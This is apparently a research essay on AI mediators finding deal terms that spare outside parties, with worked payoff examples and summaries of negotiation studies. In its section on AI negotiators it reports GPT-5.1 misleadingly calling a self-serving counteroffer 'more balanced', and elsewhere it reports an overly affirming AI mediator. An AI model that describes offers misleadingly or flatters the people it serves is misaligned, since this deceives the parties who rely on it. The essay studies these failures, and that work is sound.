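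Protecting an outsider this way is harder. INSPIRE offered a second round only when the two negotiators had left gains unclaimed. Neither A nor B can improve on the draft unless the other loses, so INSPIRE would not have offered them one. The swap also leaves them no better off. If only a fifth of people reopen a deal for their own benefit, fewer will presumably do so for C's. If the rivals agree at the outset to put outsiders on the agenda, they could also schedule a review of C's losses, so that it happens even if neither asks for it.

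### Which package should the mediator aim for?

Even with complete information, a mediator has to decide what counts as the best package. The table shows which package it would choose in the example under each of three plausible objectives. Under the last one, the mediator multiplies C's gains by a weight, w, before adding up all the gains.

| Objective | Weapons | Inspections | Trade | A | B | C |
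|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both draft gains, then minimise C's loss | destroyed | intrusive | wide | 7 | 8 | -1 |
| Allow no harm to C, then maximise A × B | destroyed | intrusive | narrow | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Maximise A + B + w × C, with w below 1/6 | moved | intrusive | wide | 9 | 7 | -7 |
| The same, with w between 1/6 and 2 | destroyed | intrusive | wide | 7 | 8 | -1 |
| The same, with w above 2 | destroyed | intrusive | narrow | 6 | 7 | 0 |

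If the mediator preserves what each rival gains from the draft, neither has a reason to refuse the new terms, but C is protected only if a suitable swap happens to exist. Without the inspections issue, there would be no swap, and the mediator would return the draft unchanged, leaving C with its full loss of 7.

A mediator that allows no harm first rules out every package that hurts C, then picks the remaining one with the highest product of the rivals' gains. Two packages qualify, with products of 6 × 7 = 42 and 4 × 8 = 32, so it proposes the first. Economists often use the product for bargaining because it favours balanced outcomes and because multiplying all of one side's numbers by ten does not change the choice. The drawback of allowing no harm is that the mediator would give up any amount of gain for the rivals to save C from a trivial loss, and it would have nothing to propose if every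 package did C some harm.

The weighted sum allows some harm if the rivals gain enough from it. Each of the two turning points comes from a single issue. Moving the weapons is worth 8 to the rivals and harms C by 6, while destroying them is worth 7, so the mediator prefers to move them when 8 − 6w > 7, or w < 1/6. Wide trade is worth 4 and harms C by 1, while narrow trade is worth 2, so the mediator prefers narrow terms when w > 2. Choosing w is difficult because neither the rivals nor C have authorised the mediator to decide how many units of the rivals' gains one unit of C's loss should outweigh.

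Work on AI mediation commonly counts only the interests of the parties directly involved. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz consider people who choose AI agents to act for them, and a mediator that steers those choices. For most of the paper, they define social welfare as the sum of the players' utilities. Robu and Klein's mediator likewise maximises the sum of the two negotiators' utilities. In the example, this means setting w to zero. The mediator would recommend moving the weapons towards C, and C would lose as much as under the draft. B would get 1 less than under the draft, so A would have to pay B to agree.

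Madmon and Tennenholtz mention the product of utilities as an alternative, but without a rule against harm it selects the same package, since 9 × 7 is the largest product in the table. They acknowledge that mediation may hurt companies outside the interaction, and suggest modelling those companies as players when the effects are significant. If C counts as a player in the sum, w is 1 and the mediator proposes (7, 8, -1). Making C a player in the product would not work here, because no package gives C more than zero.

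It seems best to start with the package that keeps both draft gains, since the mediator can defend it to A and B in terms of their own interests. It can then show them that sparing C completely would mean giving up 1 each in this case. The weighted sum is more useful for exploring, because the mediator can try several values of w to see which packages deserve a closer look without committing to any of them.

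### When there are too many packages to check

The worked example has only eight packages, but a deal with eight issues and five options for each has 5⁸, or 390,625, possible packages. Given the value of each package, a computer can check them all almost instantly. But a diplomat judging one package a minute would need 271 days of nonstop work, so the mediator has to use far fewer questions to learn what the rivals want.

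This is manageable if the issues are independent, meaning that the value of an option on one issue does not depend on which options are chosen on the others. Each rival then has to value only 40 options. The mediator can maximise the weighted sum by picking the best option on each issue separately, as in the calculation of the turning points above.

Keeping both rivals' gains from the draft is harder, even with independent issues, because a loss to A on weapons has to be made up on another issue. The mediator can add the issues one at a time and keep running totals. After weapons and inspections, the example has two combinations that give A 5 and B 6. Moving the weapons with light inspections harms C by 6, while destroying them with intrusive inspections does C no harm. Whatever the trade terms are, the first combination can never lead to a better result for C than the second, so the mediator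 drops it. With 20 issues of five options each, there are about 95 trillion packages. But if each option is worth a whole number from 0 to 10 to each rival, there are at most 40,401 pairs of totals for A and B, and the mediator needs to keep only the combination that harms C least for each pair.

Many issues are not independent. Destroying the weapons may be worth much less to B if inspections are too light to confirm that A has done it. Robu and Klein write such preferences for yes-or-no issues as follows, where x is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

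U = sum of aᵢxᵢ + sum of aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + …

The first sum gives the value of each issue by itself. The second adds or subtracts value when two issues are both settled with a yes, and further terms do the same for larger groups. A utility graph shows each issue as a point and joins two issues with a line if their values depend on each other.

The search can be much shorter if the graph falls into clusters. In a treaty, for example, weapons, inspections and the withdrawal timetable might all affect one another, as might tariffs, quotas and customs checks, with the two clusters linked only by whether the border is open. The mediator assumes an open border and finds the best terms for each cluster separately, then does the same for a closed border and compares the two results. In a similar example by Robu and Klein with eight yes-or-no issues, this reduces 256 evaluations to 48. They also describe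 100 issues that split into five clusters of 20 once the mediator fixes six linking issues. A full search would take about 1.27 × 10³⁰ evaluations, while the divided search takes about 335 million.

How much this helps depends on the pattern of links. Robu and Klein generated graphs with 50 issues and 50 links. The search took about 61,000 evaluations on average when a few issues had many links and most had one or two, but about 807,000 when the links were spread at random. If nearly every issue depends on every other, the method barely shortens the search. Robu and Klein expect real preferences to resemble the easier pattern, which is common in online networks, but they tested only computer-generated graphs.

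Even 61,000 evaluations are far more than a government could make. They are computed with a formula, so someone first has to use a much smaller number of real answers from governments to build that formula and work out which issues are linked. The mediator would also have to include links that matter only to C. For instance, missiles near C's border might do it more harm if a trade deal has also left it unable to pay for its own defence.

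For most treaties, it may be enough to search for changes to one or two issues in the existing draft. With eight issues and five options each, there are 32 ways to change one issue and 448 ways to change two. The swap in the example changes two issues, so this search would find it.

### New options, new issues and conditional clauses

If no package on the list spares C, the mediator can add new options. Suppose A and B could store their weapons deep inside their own territory, with payoffs of (4, 4, 0), so that this is worth as much to them as moving the weapons towards C. Combined with intrusive inspections and wide trade, this would give A 9 and B 7, and C would lose 1. The total rises from 14, the best available without this option, to 15, which is just enough for the rivals to keep their draft gains and leave C unharmed. A pays 1 to B and 1 to C, and the outcome is (7, 8, 0).

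A new issue can help if the countries cannot pay each other. Suppose A wants to use a port in B, which would be worth 3 to A and cost B 1. B would not add this to the draft without getting something in return. But if A destroys its weapons and gets the port, while inspections stay light and trade wide, the result is (8, 8, -1). This improves on the earlier swap in one respect, because A now gains 1 compared with the draft and so has its own reason to agree. The mediator also has to check the new issue for harm, because C will lose business if A currently ships its goods through C.

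Conditional clauses also widen the range of deals the rivals can make. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) simulated contracts between a caterer and a customer in which ingredient prices changed, food spoiled and deliveries went missing. A contract could include rules for a shortfall, such as letting the caterer substitute another dish of equal value or make up the missing meals later. The researchers calculated the best contracts that two fully honest parties could write, and found that such clauses could give the parties more without making the contract less likely to be kept. Current AI negotiators seldom add these clauses unless someone prompts them to.

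A conditional clause is especially useful when the rivals deny that C will be harmed. Suppose A and B put the chance that wide trade will reduce C's exports at 10%, while C's own economists put it at 60%. The mediator could propose that if C's exports fall by more than a set amount, A and B will cut their tariffs on its goods until sales recover. If the rivals would lose 2 between them from these cuts, they should expect to lose only 0.2 on average by their own forecast, whereas they would lose 2 for certain under narrow trade terms. If their forecast is wrong, the clause still limits C's loss. Since the expected loss is small if C is as safe as they claim, the mediator has some reason to doubt their forecast if they refuse the clause. Someone other than A and B would need to measure the exports.

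### Rivals who misstate their priorities

Everything so far assumes that A and B answer the mediator's questions honestly, but each has a reason not to. A rival that exaggerates how much it would lose by making a concession may get more in return.

Suppose A tells the mediator that it would lose 4 by destroying its weapons, when it would really lose 2. By A's figures, the swap with intrusive inspections would leave it with 5 instead of 7. A mediator that has promised to keep both draft gains will therefore reject the swap or ask B to add something, which B cannot do without falling below its own 8. If B refuses, the rivals sign the draft. A still gets its 7, so it loses nothing from the failed bluff, but C loses 7 instead of 1. Because Raiffa's provisional deal secures both rivals' draft gains, it protects them from each other but also lets them bluff while the outsider bears the loss.

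A party can also gain by lying. When the mediator allows no harm and maximises the product, it picks the package with intrusive inspections, (6, 7, 0), over the one with light inspections, (4, 8, 0). If B understates the value of intrusive inspections by 2, the mediator calculates 6 × 5 = 30 for the first package and 4 × 8 = 32 for the second, so it picks the second. B then gets 8 instead of 7, while A gets 4 instead of 6.

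The weighted sum is open to cruder exaggeration, because it depends on the size of the numbers each side reports. With w at 1, A can keep its weapons by claiming that moving them is worth more than 9 to it, when the true figure is 4. The mediator can limit this by giving each rival 100 points to divide among the issues, so that A has to understate the importance of something else whenever it overstates that of the weapons. But if both rivals would rather avoid the trouble of destroying weapons, both can falsely say that destroying them is out of the question, and the mediator will have no conflicting answer to make it suspicious.

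No set of questions removes the problem entirely. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* cites a 1983 proof by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite that two parties with private information cannot, in general, be sure of reaching every deal that would benefit both, unless an outsider subsidises them. In a standard example, a buyer and a seller each know only what an item is worth to themselves, and each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. Each names a price, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. In the best-known equilibrium, the buyer offers less than the item is worth to her when she values it highly, and the seller asks for more than his true minimum when he values it little. As a result, they trade only if the item is worth at least 25 more to the buyer than to the seller, and they miss every deal with a smaller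 gain, even though it would have benefited both.

If the rivals lie about their priorities, they may miss deals that would have spared a third country, C, a great deal of harm without leaving either rival worse off. A mediator can make lying less attractive. The Program on Negotiation recommends presenting several offers at once, which lets a negotiator explore options without committing to any or revealing a favourite. A mediator could show A several packages that should be equally good for it if its stated priorities are true. If A clearly prefers one, the mediator should recheck those priorities.

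The mediator can also make bluffing risky. A loses nothing by rejecting the first swap, since it gets 7 either way. But the package with the port gives A 8. If the mediator offers that package only once, and A believes this, A will give up a gain by pretending that it isn't enough. A might still refuse honestly, because of a concern the mediator never asked about. If A refuses, the mediator should ask what is missing and add whatever A names to the agenda. If A can't name anything, a bluff becomes the more likely explanation.

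## Do people and current AI systems find such terms?

A mediator that searches for harmless terms is most useful if negotiators would otherwise miss them. Rivals may understandably not spare an outsider if doing so makes the deal worse for them. It is less obvious what they do when it doesn't, as with the swap of destroyed weapons and intrusive inspections in the worked example. Psychologists have tested what people do in this situation. Several tests of AI systems from 2025 and 2026 measure only whether a model can help the parties who are present.

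### Negotiators who could help outsiders for free

Zhang and colleagues ran four experiments with 458 students in Germany, who could win a bonus tied to their results. The participants played managers of trading posts negotiating over eight resources, such as wood, iron and salt. Each resource had five possible settlements, ranging from one manager's favorite to the other's. The deal also determined how many points went to outsiders.

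The researchers chose the payoffs so that a pair could improve the outsiders' results without lowering its own joint total. Stone and iron in the second experiment are an example.

| How the pair divides stone and iron | First manager | Second manager | All outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both split evenly | 280 | 280 | 800 |
| First takes the iron, second the stone | 280 | 280 | 960 |
| First takes the stone, second the iron | 280 | 280 | 640 |

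The managers value stone and iron equally, so they have no selfish reason to prefer any of the three divisions. The outsiders get 50% more from the second division than from the third.

In this experiment, 31 pairs negotiated face to face for 25 minutes. Clever trades in four of the eight resources, including stone and iron, could benefit only the outsiders, while those in the other four could benefit only the pair. The pair and the outsiders could each score between 2,400 and 3,040 points. On average, the pairs got 2,836 for themselves and 2,741 for the outsiders.

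Splitting every resource evenly would have given each group 2,720 points, and trading could add at most 320 more, so the gap is larger than it looks. The pairs gained 116 of those 320 points for themselves and only 21 for the outsiders, who did little better than if nobody had thought about them. The pairs had a sheet listing what the outsiders valued, but they had to learn their partner's priorities by talking. The researchers had also told the participants that they might negotiate with the outsiders directly six months later.

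Zhang and colleagues call this neglect the proximity effect. They had already found signs of it in their first experiment, in which 76 people worked alone online and could see everyone's payoffs. The participants' offers were worth 3,441 points to all three parties combined when the useful trades were with the other negotiator, and 3,325 when they were with the outsider. The difference was barely statistically significant, but it suggests that people favour a negotiating partner even when they are working alone.

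### Outsiders who lose when the negotiators gain

The third experiment, with 105 pairs, varied whether the outsiders' interests matched the negotiators' or opposed them. In both cases, the pair could again help the outsiders without lowering its joint total. The figures are average points for everyone combined, out of a possible 3,440 to 4,800.

| Outsiders' interests | Useful trades benefit the pair | Useful trades benefit the outsiders |
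|---|---|---|
| Match the negotiators' | 4,524 | 4,461 |
| Oppose the negotiators' | 4,471 | 4,173 |

The negotiators found trades for the outsiders about as well as for themselves when the outsiders' interests matched their own, but they missed many of the trades that would have helped outsiders with opposing interests. The researchers also scored the negotiators' proposals during the talks, from -16 to 16, by how consistently they traded less important issues for more important ones. For trades that would have helped the outsiders, the average score was 7.05 when interests matched and 0.41, or almost no systematic trading, when they were opposed.

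Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can find these trades but lack the motivation. This seems plausible, although shared interests may also be easier to reason about. Either explanation is discouraging for a country like C, which loses from the weapons and trade terms that benefit A and B most.

In the fourth experiment, the outsiders' interests were always opposed. Before the talks, about half of the 55 pairs answered four questions about their future dealings with the outsiders, such as how their decisions now might affect the outsiders' behaviour later. The other pairs answered questions about the goods. The questions about the future raised the outsiders' average from 1,814 to 1,921 and barely changed the pairs' own results, which were 2,079 without these questions and 2,091 with them. The gap between the pairs and the outsiders shrank by about a third.

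A mediator could easily put similar questions to two governments. But the questions appeal partly to self-interest, because they remind negotiators that the outsiders may one day be able to respond. They may work less well when the outsider is a small country that can do little to either rival.

The participants were students playing for points, and a diplomat with a career and a country's reputation at stake may behave differently. The students also knew exactly what each outcome was worth to the outsiders, which real negotiators seldom do. The outsiders could gain more or fewer points but never lose any. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people bargained more selfishly over burdens than over benefits, so negotiators may neglect outsiders even more when deciding where to put missiles.

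### An AI mediator with full information

A mediator could make up for this lack of motivation if it can find the trades. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this. They gave two copies of the same language model a stock of goods each and told each copy to barter for its own benefit.

In one market that follows their rules, A has two units of X and one of Y, while B has one of X and two of Y. A unit of X is worth 45 to A and 95 to B. A unit of Y is worth 55 to A and 5 to B. If A gives two X for two Y, A gains 20 and B gains 180. The total of 200 is the most any trade can produce. A can gain more by offering only one X for two Y. A then gains 65 and B gains 85, so B still has a reason to accept, but the total falls to 150.

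An agent that knows the other's exact values can see how far it can push such an offer. Across 90 markets, agents running on GPT-6 Sol achieved 98% of the maximum total when each knew only which good the other preferred, but 91% when each knew the other's exact values. Knowing exact values helped some other models, such as Claude Sonnet 5, which improved from 72% to 86%.

For four models, the researchers also tried a mediator on 30 of the markets. The mediator was a third copy of the model, instructed to maximise the two agents' combined gains. It proposed a trade, which went ahead only if both agents accepted it in private. When the mediator knew both agents' exact values, it came close to the maximum combined gains. When it knew only their rankings, or nothing about their values, the agents did better by talking to each other directly, because they could learn from the conversation while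 the mediator had to guess.

The two arrangements differed in several ways, including the model's goal and its instructions, so Erdogan and colleagues don't attribute the result only to who had the information. Still, the result supports the idea that a mediator should collect priorities in private and not share them. Their auction experiments also support this. Three buyers and three sellers each named a price. In one version they knew only how the others ranked, and in the other they knew exactly what the good was worth to everyone. With exact values, sellers asked for more and most models' buyers offered less, so many worthwhile sales didn't happen. Claude Opus 5.5's share of the possible gains fell from 95% to 64%, and Grok 4.7's fell from 97% to 62%.

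The result is less encouraging for outsiders, because a mediator that has to estimate C's losses resembles the poorly informed one in the experiment, which did worse than no mediator. The markets with a mediator also had only two goods. The researchers tested harder markets, with ten goods, only without a mediator. In those, GPT-5.1 achieved only 64% of the maximum with rankings and 80% with exact values.

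### AI negotiators that fail their own side

If governments let AI agents negotiate for them, a mediator can't be sure that a package is good for a rival just because the rival's agent accepts it. When Claude Sonnet 5's agents bargained over a price without knowing the other side's value, in 8.9% of negotiations they tried to accept an offer that would have left them worse off than no deal. This never happened when they had full information. In the simulated catering contracts of Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 15.1% of deals left a party worse off. There is little reason to expect agents that make such mistakes about their own interests to look after a third country's.

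AI systems can also describe offers misleadingly. In one barter that Erdogan and colleagues describe, GPT-5.1 called its counteroffer "more balanced" although it raised GPT-5.1's share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent objected, and they agreed on a fairer split. An outsider like C has nobody in the talks to object, so the mediator should calculate how each package affects C instead of relying on the rivals' agents to describe it.

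### AI mediators in disputes with people

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested AI mediation with 164 people. Each person played an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer, always played by an AI model, claimed to have received the wrong one. The two could bargain over a refund, apologies and the negative reviews they had posted about each other. An AI mediator could step in during 55 of the disputes and a human mediator during 50, while the other 59 had no mediator. Both kinds of mediator could see what each side cared about most.

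The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, and the human mediators did so at 7% of theirs. The AI's suggestions could be specific, such as a refund if the buyer returned the jersey and paid for shipping. One human mediator just told both sides that they would have to compromise. Negative emotion in the sellers' messages, as rated by another AI model, fell after the AI mediator spoke but did not fall significantly after a human mediator did.

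It's less certain that the AI mediator led to better deals. When the two sides' priorities differed more, and so they had more to gain from trading, disputes with an AI mediator seemed to benefit more than those with a human one, but this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The buyer or seller walked away from 47% of disputes with an AI mediator, 58% with a human one and 54% with none, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The human mediators were novices recruited online, so the study does not show how AI compares with an experienced diplomat.

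The jersey dispute also affects outsiders, though the scoring doesn't count them. Hale and Gratch describe a trade that would create large joint gains, in which a buyer who mostly wants a refund gets one from a seller who mostly wants the bad review taken down. If the review was accurate, later customers lose a useful warning. This is a small case of Bazerman's parasitic value creation, and a score that counts only the buyer and the seller rewards a mediator for arranging it. There may be a harmless alternative. In one of its suggestions, the AI mediator proposed that both sides update their reviews to say how they had resolved the dispute, which would at least leave later customers some information.

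### Learning what each side wants

Both studies gave the mediator some or all of the parties' priorities, which it would have to find out in real talks. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) tests how well an AI system does this in a private conversation before the talks begin. In the study, 38 students prepared for a dispute with two fictional roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Each student talked for eight to ten minutes with either a professional mediator or a system built on GPT-4o. The system's estimates of the students' preferences had an average error (root mean square) of 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the human mediators.

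The conversations also seem to have affected what the students wanted. The AI system affirmed what they said in 36.6% of its messages, about twice as often as the human mediators. Afterwards, students who had talked to it rated the issues 0.20 points more important on a five-point scale, while those who had talked to a human rated them 0.36 points less important. This matters for redesign because a mediator that keeps telling A its attachment to its weapons is understandable may make A less willing to destroy them.

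Bergen and Kraus then told the system to challenge vague answers and be less agreeable. In a second study with 22 new students, the share of affirming messages fell to 16.8%, but trust in the mediator no longer rose significantly. In the first study, neither the AI system nor the human mediators made students feel significantly more prepared to see things from their roommates' point of view. It may be even harder to get people to consider someone who won't take part in the negotiation. The students did not go on to negotiate, so the studies do not show whether better preparation leads to better deals.

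### Agreement is not the same as a good deal

Some tests measure how far a mediator brings the parties together. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) simulated six negotiations based on Harvard teaching cases, such as a drug company and a health insurer arguing over a contract. Claude Sonnet 4 played all the participants. One mediator had simple instructions, while the other had instructions based on mediation theory and looked for misunderstandings, strong emotions and faulty reasoning before it spoke. A separate model judged how much the parties agreed throughout the talks.

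The table shows how much agreement rose, in percentage points, depending on how the simulated participants behaved.

| Participants' behaviour | No mediator | Simple mediator | Theory-based mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No set style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

Compared with no mediator, the theory-based mediator helped most when the parties were competing or accommodating. When the parties avoided difficult topics, results were worse with either mediator than without one. Each figure is an average of only 30 conversations, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

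The second row is particularly relevant to outsiders. The researchers noticed that agreement often dropped right after interventions that their judge had rated highly, and they suggest that good mediation sometimes has to bring disagreements into the open. A mediator that brings up C's losses raises a topic that A and B might prefer to avoid, so agreement may well fall. If developers train or choose mediators by how much agreement they produce, they may end up with ones that leave C out of the discussion. In the worked example, A and B already agree on a draft that makes C 7 units worse off, so that draft would score very well on such a measure.

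In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured the value of the deals instead. Their benchmark, AgenticPay, has 160 tasks in which AI buyers and sellers negotiate deals such as online purchases and flat rentals. To increase their combined gains, the agents have to trade concessions on terms other than price, such as the length of a lease, without knowing how much the other side values those terms.

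The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 42.3 out of 100. The score also rewards reaching a deal quickly, so it is not the percentage of possible gains achieved. But the researchers report that the agents usually reached a deal but missed trades that would have created more value. The average score was 5.7 points lower in markets with several buyers and sellers than in one-to-one bargaining. GPT-6 Sol's 98% in the barter experiments suggests that models can do much better with only two goods and when each agent knows which one the other prefers.

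Poor drafts from AI negotiators could make it easier to spare outsiders, because they leave unclaimed gains that a redesign can use. This advantage would shrink as the negotiators improve.

### A test with an absent party

None of these AI tests measures how a deal affects anyone outside the talks. The barter experiments, the jersey dispute and AgenticPay score only the parties who trade or bargain. ProMediate measures agreement among those present, and Bergen and Kraus study how one party prepares. A mediator could do well in all of them and still recommend moving the missiles towards C.

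A suitable test could combine the payoffs from Zhang and colleagues with the mediator from Erdogan and colleagues. Two negotiators would start with a draft deal that benefits both of them but harms an outsider. The mediator could propose other deals, and the draft would stand unless both negotiators accepted a new one. Since the researchers would know every payoff, they could calculate how much of the outsider's loss was avoidable without reducing either negotiator's gain, and measure how much of that avoidable loss the mediator removed.

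In the worked example, the swap makes 6 of C's 7 units of loss avoidable, so a mediator that gets both rivals to accept it scores 6 out of 6. A mediator that also persuades them to accept narrow trade terms spares C completely but leaves the rivals worse off. The test should therefore report all three parties' results, not just C's.

The test also needs a comparison with chance. C's loss averages 3.5 across the eight packages in the example, so a mediator that imposed one at random would halve C's loss on average without understanding the dispute. Letting the rivals keep the draft makes the test harder, because the swap is the only alternative that leaves neither of them worse off.

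The researchers should tell some mediators only to help the two negotiators, to see whether a model considers outsiders without prompting, and tell others to avoid harming outsiders, to see whether it can find suitable terms when asked. They could also give some mediators C's payoffs as numbers and others only background material, such as trade figures and a map of missile ranges. If a mediator did well with the numbers but badly with the background material, the difficulty would be in estimating C's loss, not in searching for terms.

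Some of the disputes, like the mineral exporters' price agreement, should have no solution that keeps both rivals' gains without harming outside parties. A mediator ought to recognise this and tell the negotiators. One that tends to please people, as the first version of Bergen and Kraus's system did, might present a poor compromise as good for everyone.

Finally, the test should compare the AI mediator with experienced human mediators, and with unmediated pairs who answer Zhang and colleagues' four questions before they start. Asking those questions takes almost no effort and closed about a third of the gap, so an AI mediator would have to close more of it to be worth the trouble.

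## How can the mediator know what outsiders would lose?

The mediator can estimate how much C would lose from a deal by asking C, asking A and B, or using a model. Any of these methods can mislead it.

### Asking the outsider

C probably knows more about its own losses than anyone else. But if the mediator asks how C would feel about missiles near its border, C learns that A and B are discussing missiles, and it may leak the news or try to stop the talks. C also has a reason to exaggerate, especially if it hopes for payment.

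The mediator can learn something from C's public record instead. Most of C's votes at the United Nations, speeches and complaints about earlier deals predate these talks, so C did not tailor them to this deal. The mediator could also ask several countries in the region to comment on a dozen possible arrangements, with the real one hidden among them. This is a little deceptive, and if C finds out, it may not answer honestly again.

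If A and B can tolerate publicity, they can publish a draft and invite comments before they sign it, much as American regulators do with proposed rules. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, collected 42.3 million comments on proposed federal rules and found that about 30% brought specialist knowledge. Agencies took wording from 11% of the comments on provisions they changed and from 26% of the comments on provisions they added. Language models made most of these classifications, though people who checked a sample of the borrowed wording confirmed 80% of it. So affected people can apparently tell officials useful things they had left out. But A and B don't have to answer C, whereas American agencies must answer significant comments. A and B may also be reluctant to change a draft by the time they publish it.

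### Asking the rivals

A and B know things that C doesn't, such as the range of the missiles and where they will go. They often, but not always, gain by playing down the harm to C. In the example, B would rather see the weapons destroyed than moved, so it might exaggerate what moving them would do to C. Both rivals gain from wide trade terms, so the mediator should expect both to say those terms won't hurt C.

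Asking the rivals for facts instead of judgements helps, because inspectors may later expose a false claim about a location, whereas "C won't mind" is only an opinion. If a rival admits that a term it wants would hurt C, the mediator can probably believe the admission.

### Modelling the loss

Some losses are fairly easy to model. A map shows which of C's cities lie within range of the missiles, and customs records show what C sells to A and B. It is much harder to estimate how much C would mind the missiles. The data may also be poor, because some countries publish few statistics and rivals can plant false information. Hirblinger (2022), in *When Mediators Need Machines (and Vice Versa)*, notes that parties to armed conflicts already use AI to manipulate what others see.

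The result also depends on who chose the model. A trade model that assumes C can easily find new customers will predict a small loss, and A and B may prefer to hire the economist who assumes this. Language models also have geopolitical leanings, which *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) measures by asking models to judge 5,555 divisive UN General Assembly resolutions without assigning the models a country. If a model's verdicts usually matched A's votes, C would have good reason to object to its use.

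### Using a language model as a stand-in for C

An AI mediator could instruct a language model to answer as C's government or as people who live in C. This keeps the talks secret, and the model would not be paid for any losses it reports. But its answers may not resemble the ones C would give.

In *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), models voted on UN Security Council draft resolutions as the representative of a given country. Nearly all the real votes were in favour, so the paper uses balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to yes votes, no votes and abstentions. Guessing would score 0.333, and GPT-4o scored 0.677 in the detailed results. (The main text gives 0.823, which appears to belong to a different task.) On votes from after the model's training data ended, its score fell to 0.528. A mediator would always be asking about a deal newer than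 the training data.

The errors also tend to run in a particular direction. Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, ran a similar test on 66 drafts that the council did not adopt. They added a point when a model voted yes for a country that had voted no, subtracted one for the reverse, and used half points for errors involving abstentions. All four models overstated support from the United States, Britain and France, by 13 to 25 points. For China, GPT-4o-mini understated support by 30 points, while the others overstated it by 4 to 9. The models also slightly overstated support from smaller countries that had served temporary terms on the council, which are more like C, though these countries had cast few no votes to test against.

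Spangher and colleagues found something similar when they gave five models 558 proposed American rules and asked how each rule should change. Only 5.1% of the models' points opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30.4% of the points in real comments. Depending on the model, just 18–30% of what it wrote matched a point a person had made. Four of the five models agreed least often with labour unions. About three quarters of the unions' points concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models' points. If a mediator relies on stand-ins to find harm, it is a serious problem when they object too seldom.

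Stand-ins seem better suited to suggesting possible losses than to measuring them. In the same experiment, GPT-5 raised 38% of the points that people had raised, and 60% when it wrote as seven kinds of stakeholder in turn. It did better mainly because it wrote far more, and most of the extra points matched nothing that people had said. But the mediator can check the extra points and drop any false alarms, while it may never notice a harm that nobody raised.

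Simulating C's citizens is also difficult. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) built simulated copies of real Americans from their answers to over 500 questions, then compared the copies' answers with the people's own in 19 new studies. The correlation averaged only 0.20. The copies' average answers were about as accurate as a survey of ten people, so a mediator that could quietly interview a dozen people from C might learn as much. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reached a correlation of 0.59 using data from a long-running German survey. The two figures may not be comparable, because correlations are much higher when researchers compute them across questions instead of across people, as Peng and colleagues point out. Few countries in C's position will have such detailed data on their citizens.

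Adding detail to the prompt does not reliably help. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) simulated people from up to six countries and measured how far the countries' answers differed. When the prompt gave only the country, the differences were 184–501% as large as those between real people. With detailed invented life stories, they shrank to 14–59%, perhaps partly because the researchers drew the details without regard to country. The simulated populations with these smaller differences usually scored best on standard measures of accuracy, so a mediator relying on those measures could pick a method that makes C sound like everyone else.

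Putting a money value on a loss adds another source of error. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) inferred money values from models' choices between travel options. The values were generally higher than human ones and changed with the prompt's wording. These tests mostly used older or smaller models than the best now available, and newer ones may do better. Until someone has tested them, a mediator should treat a simulated C as one uncertain source among several.

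### Why searching makes the errors worse

Suppose that ten packages would each cost C 3 units, and that the mediator's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2. On average the estimates are right. But the mediator picks the package that looks least harmful, and if the errors follow a bell curve, the lowest of ten estimates lies on average about 1.54 standard deviations below the true value:

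expected lowest estimate = 3 − 1.54 × 2 ≈ 0

The mediator would tell A and B that it had found a harmless package, but C would lose 3. A more thorough search would lower the chosen package's estimated loss without reducing C's actual loss. With 100 packages, the lowest estimate would average about −2, so C would seem to benefit but would still lose 3.

Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). With three equally good options and estimation errors with a standard deviation of 1, the option that looks best is on average 0.85 worse than its estimate. The gap shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the option that looks best is then more often the one that is best. Smith and Winkler first reported a gap of 0.22 when the true values are 1 apart and 0.05 when they are 2 apart. Their 2007 correction raised these figures to 0.54 and 0.21, so the gap shrinks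 more slowly than they first thought.

Packages in a negotiation also share options, so the mediator's errors in estimating their harm are not independent. If it underestimates the harm from moving the weapons, it makes the same mistake in every package that moves them. This leaves fewer separate chances for a package to look less harmful than it is, but the mediator will still tend to choose the options whose harm it has underestimated.

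### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate towards what the mediator expected before it looked at that package:

corrected loss = prior average + k × (estimate − prior average)

Here k is the variance of the true losses divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. Suppose that C loses 3 on average from packages of this kind, and that the true losses and the errors each have a standard deviation of 2. Then k is 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5, and the correction changes an estimate of 0 to 1.5. The lowest of ten estimates averages about −1.4, which the correction changes to 0.8. C does lose 0.8 on average from the chosen package, so the search reduces C's loss but does not give C a gain.

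The mediator can partly work out k from the estimates. If C would really lose 3 under every one of the ten packages, the estimates will vary about as much as errors alone would cause. That suggests a k near zero, which moves every estimate back to about 3. Ten estimates are a small sample, though, and the calculation also depends on how large the mediator's errors usually are. If the mediator underestimates them, it will correct too little.

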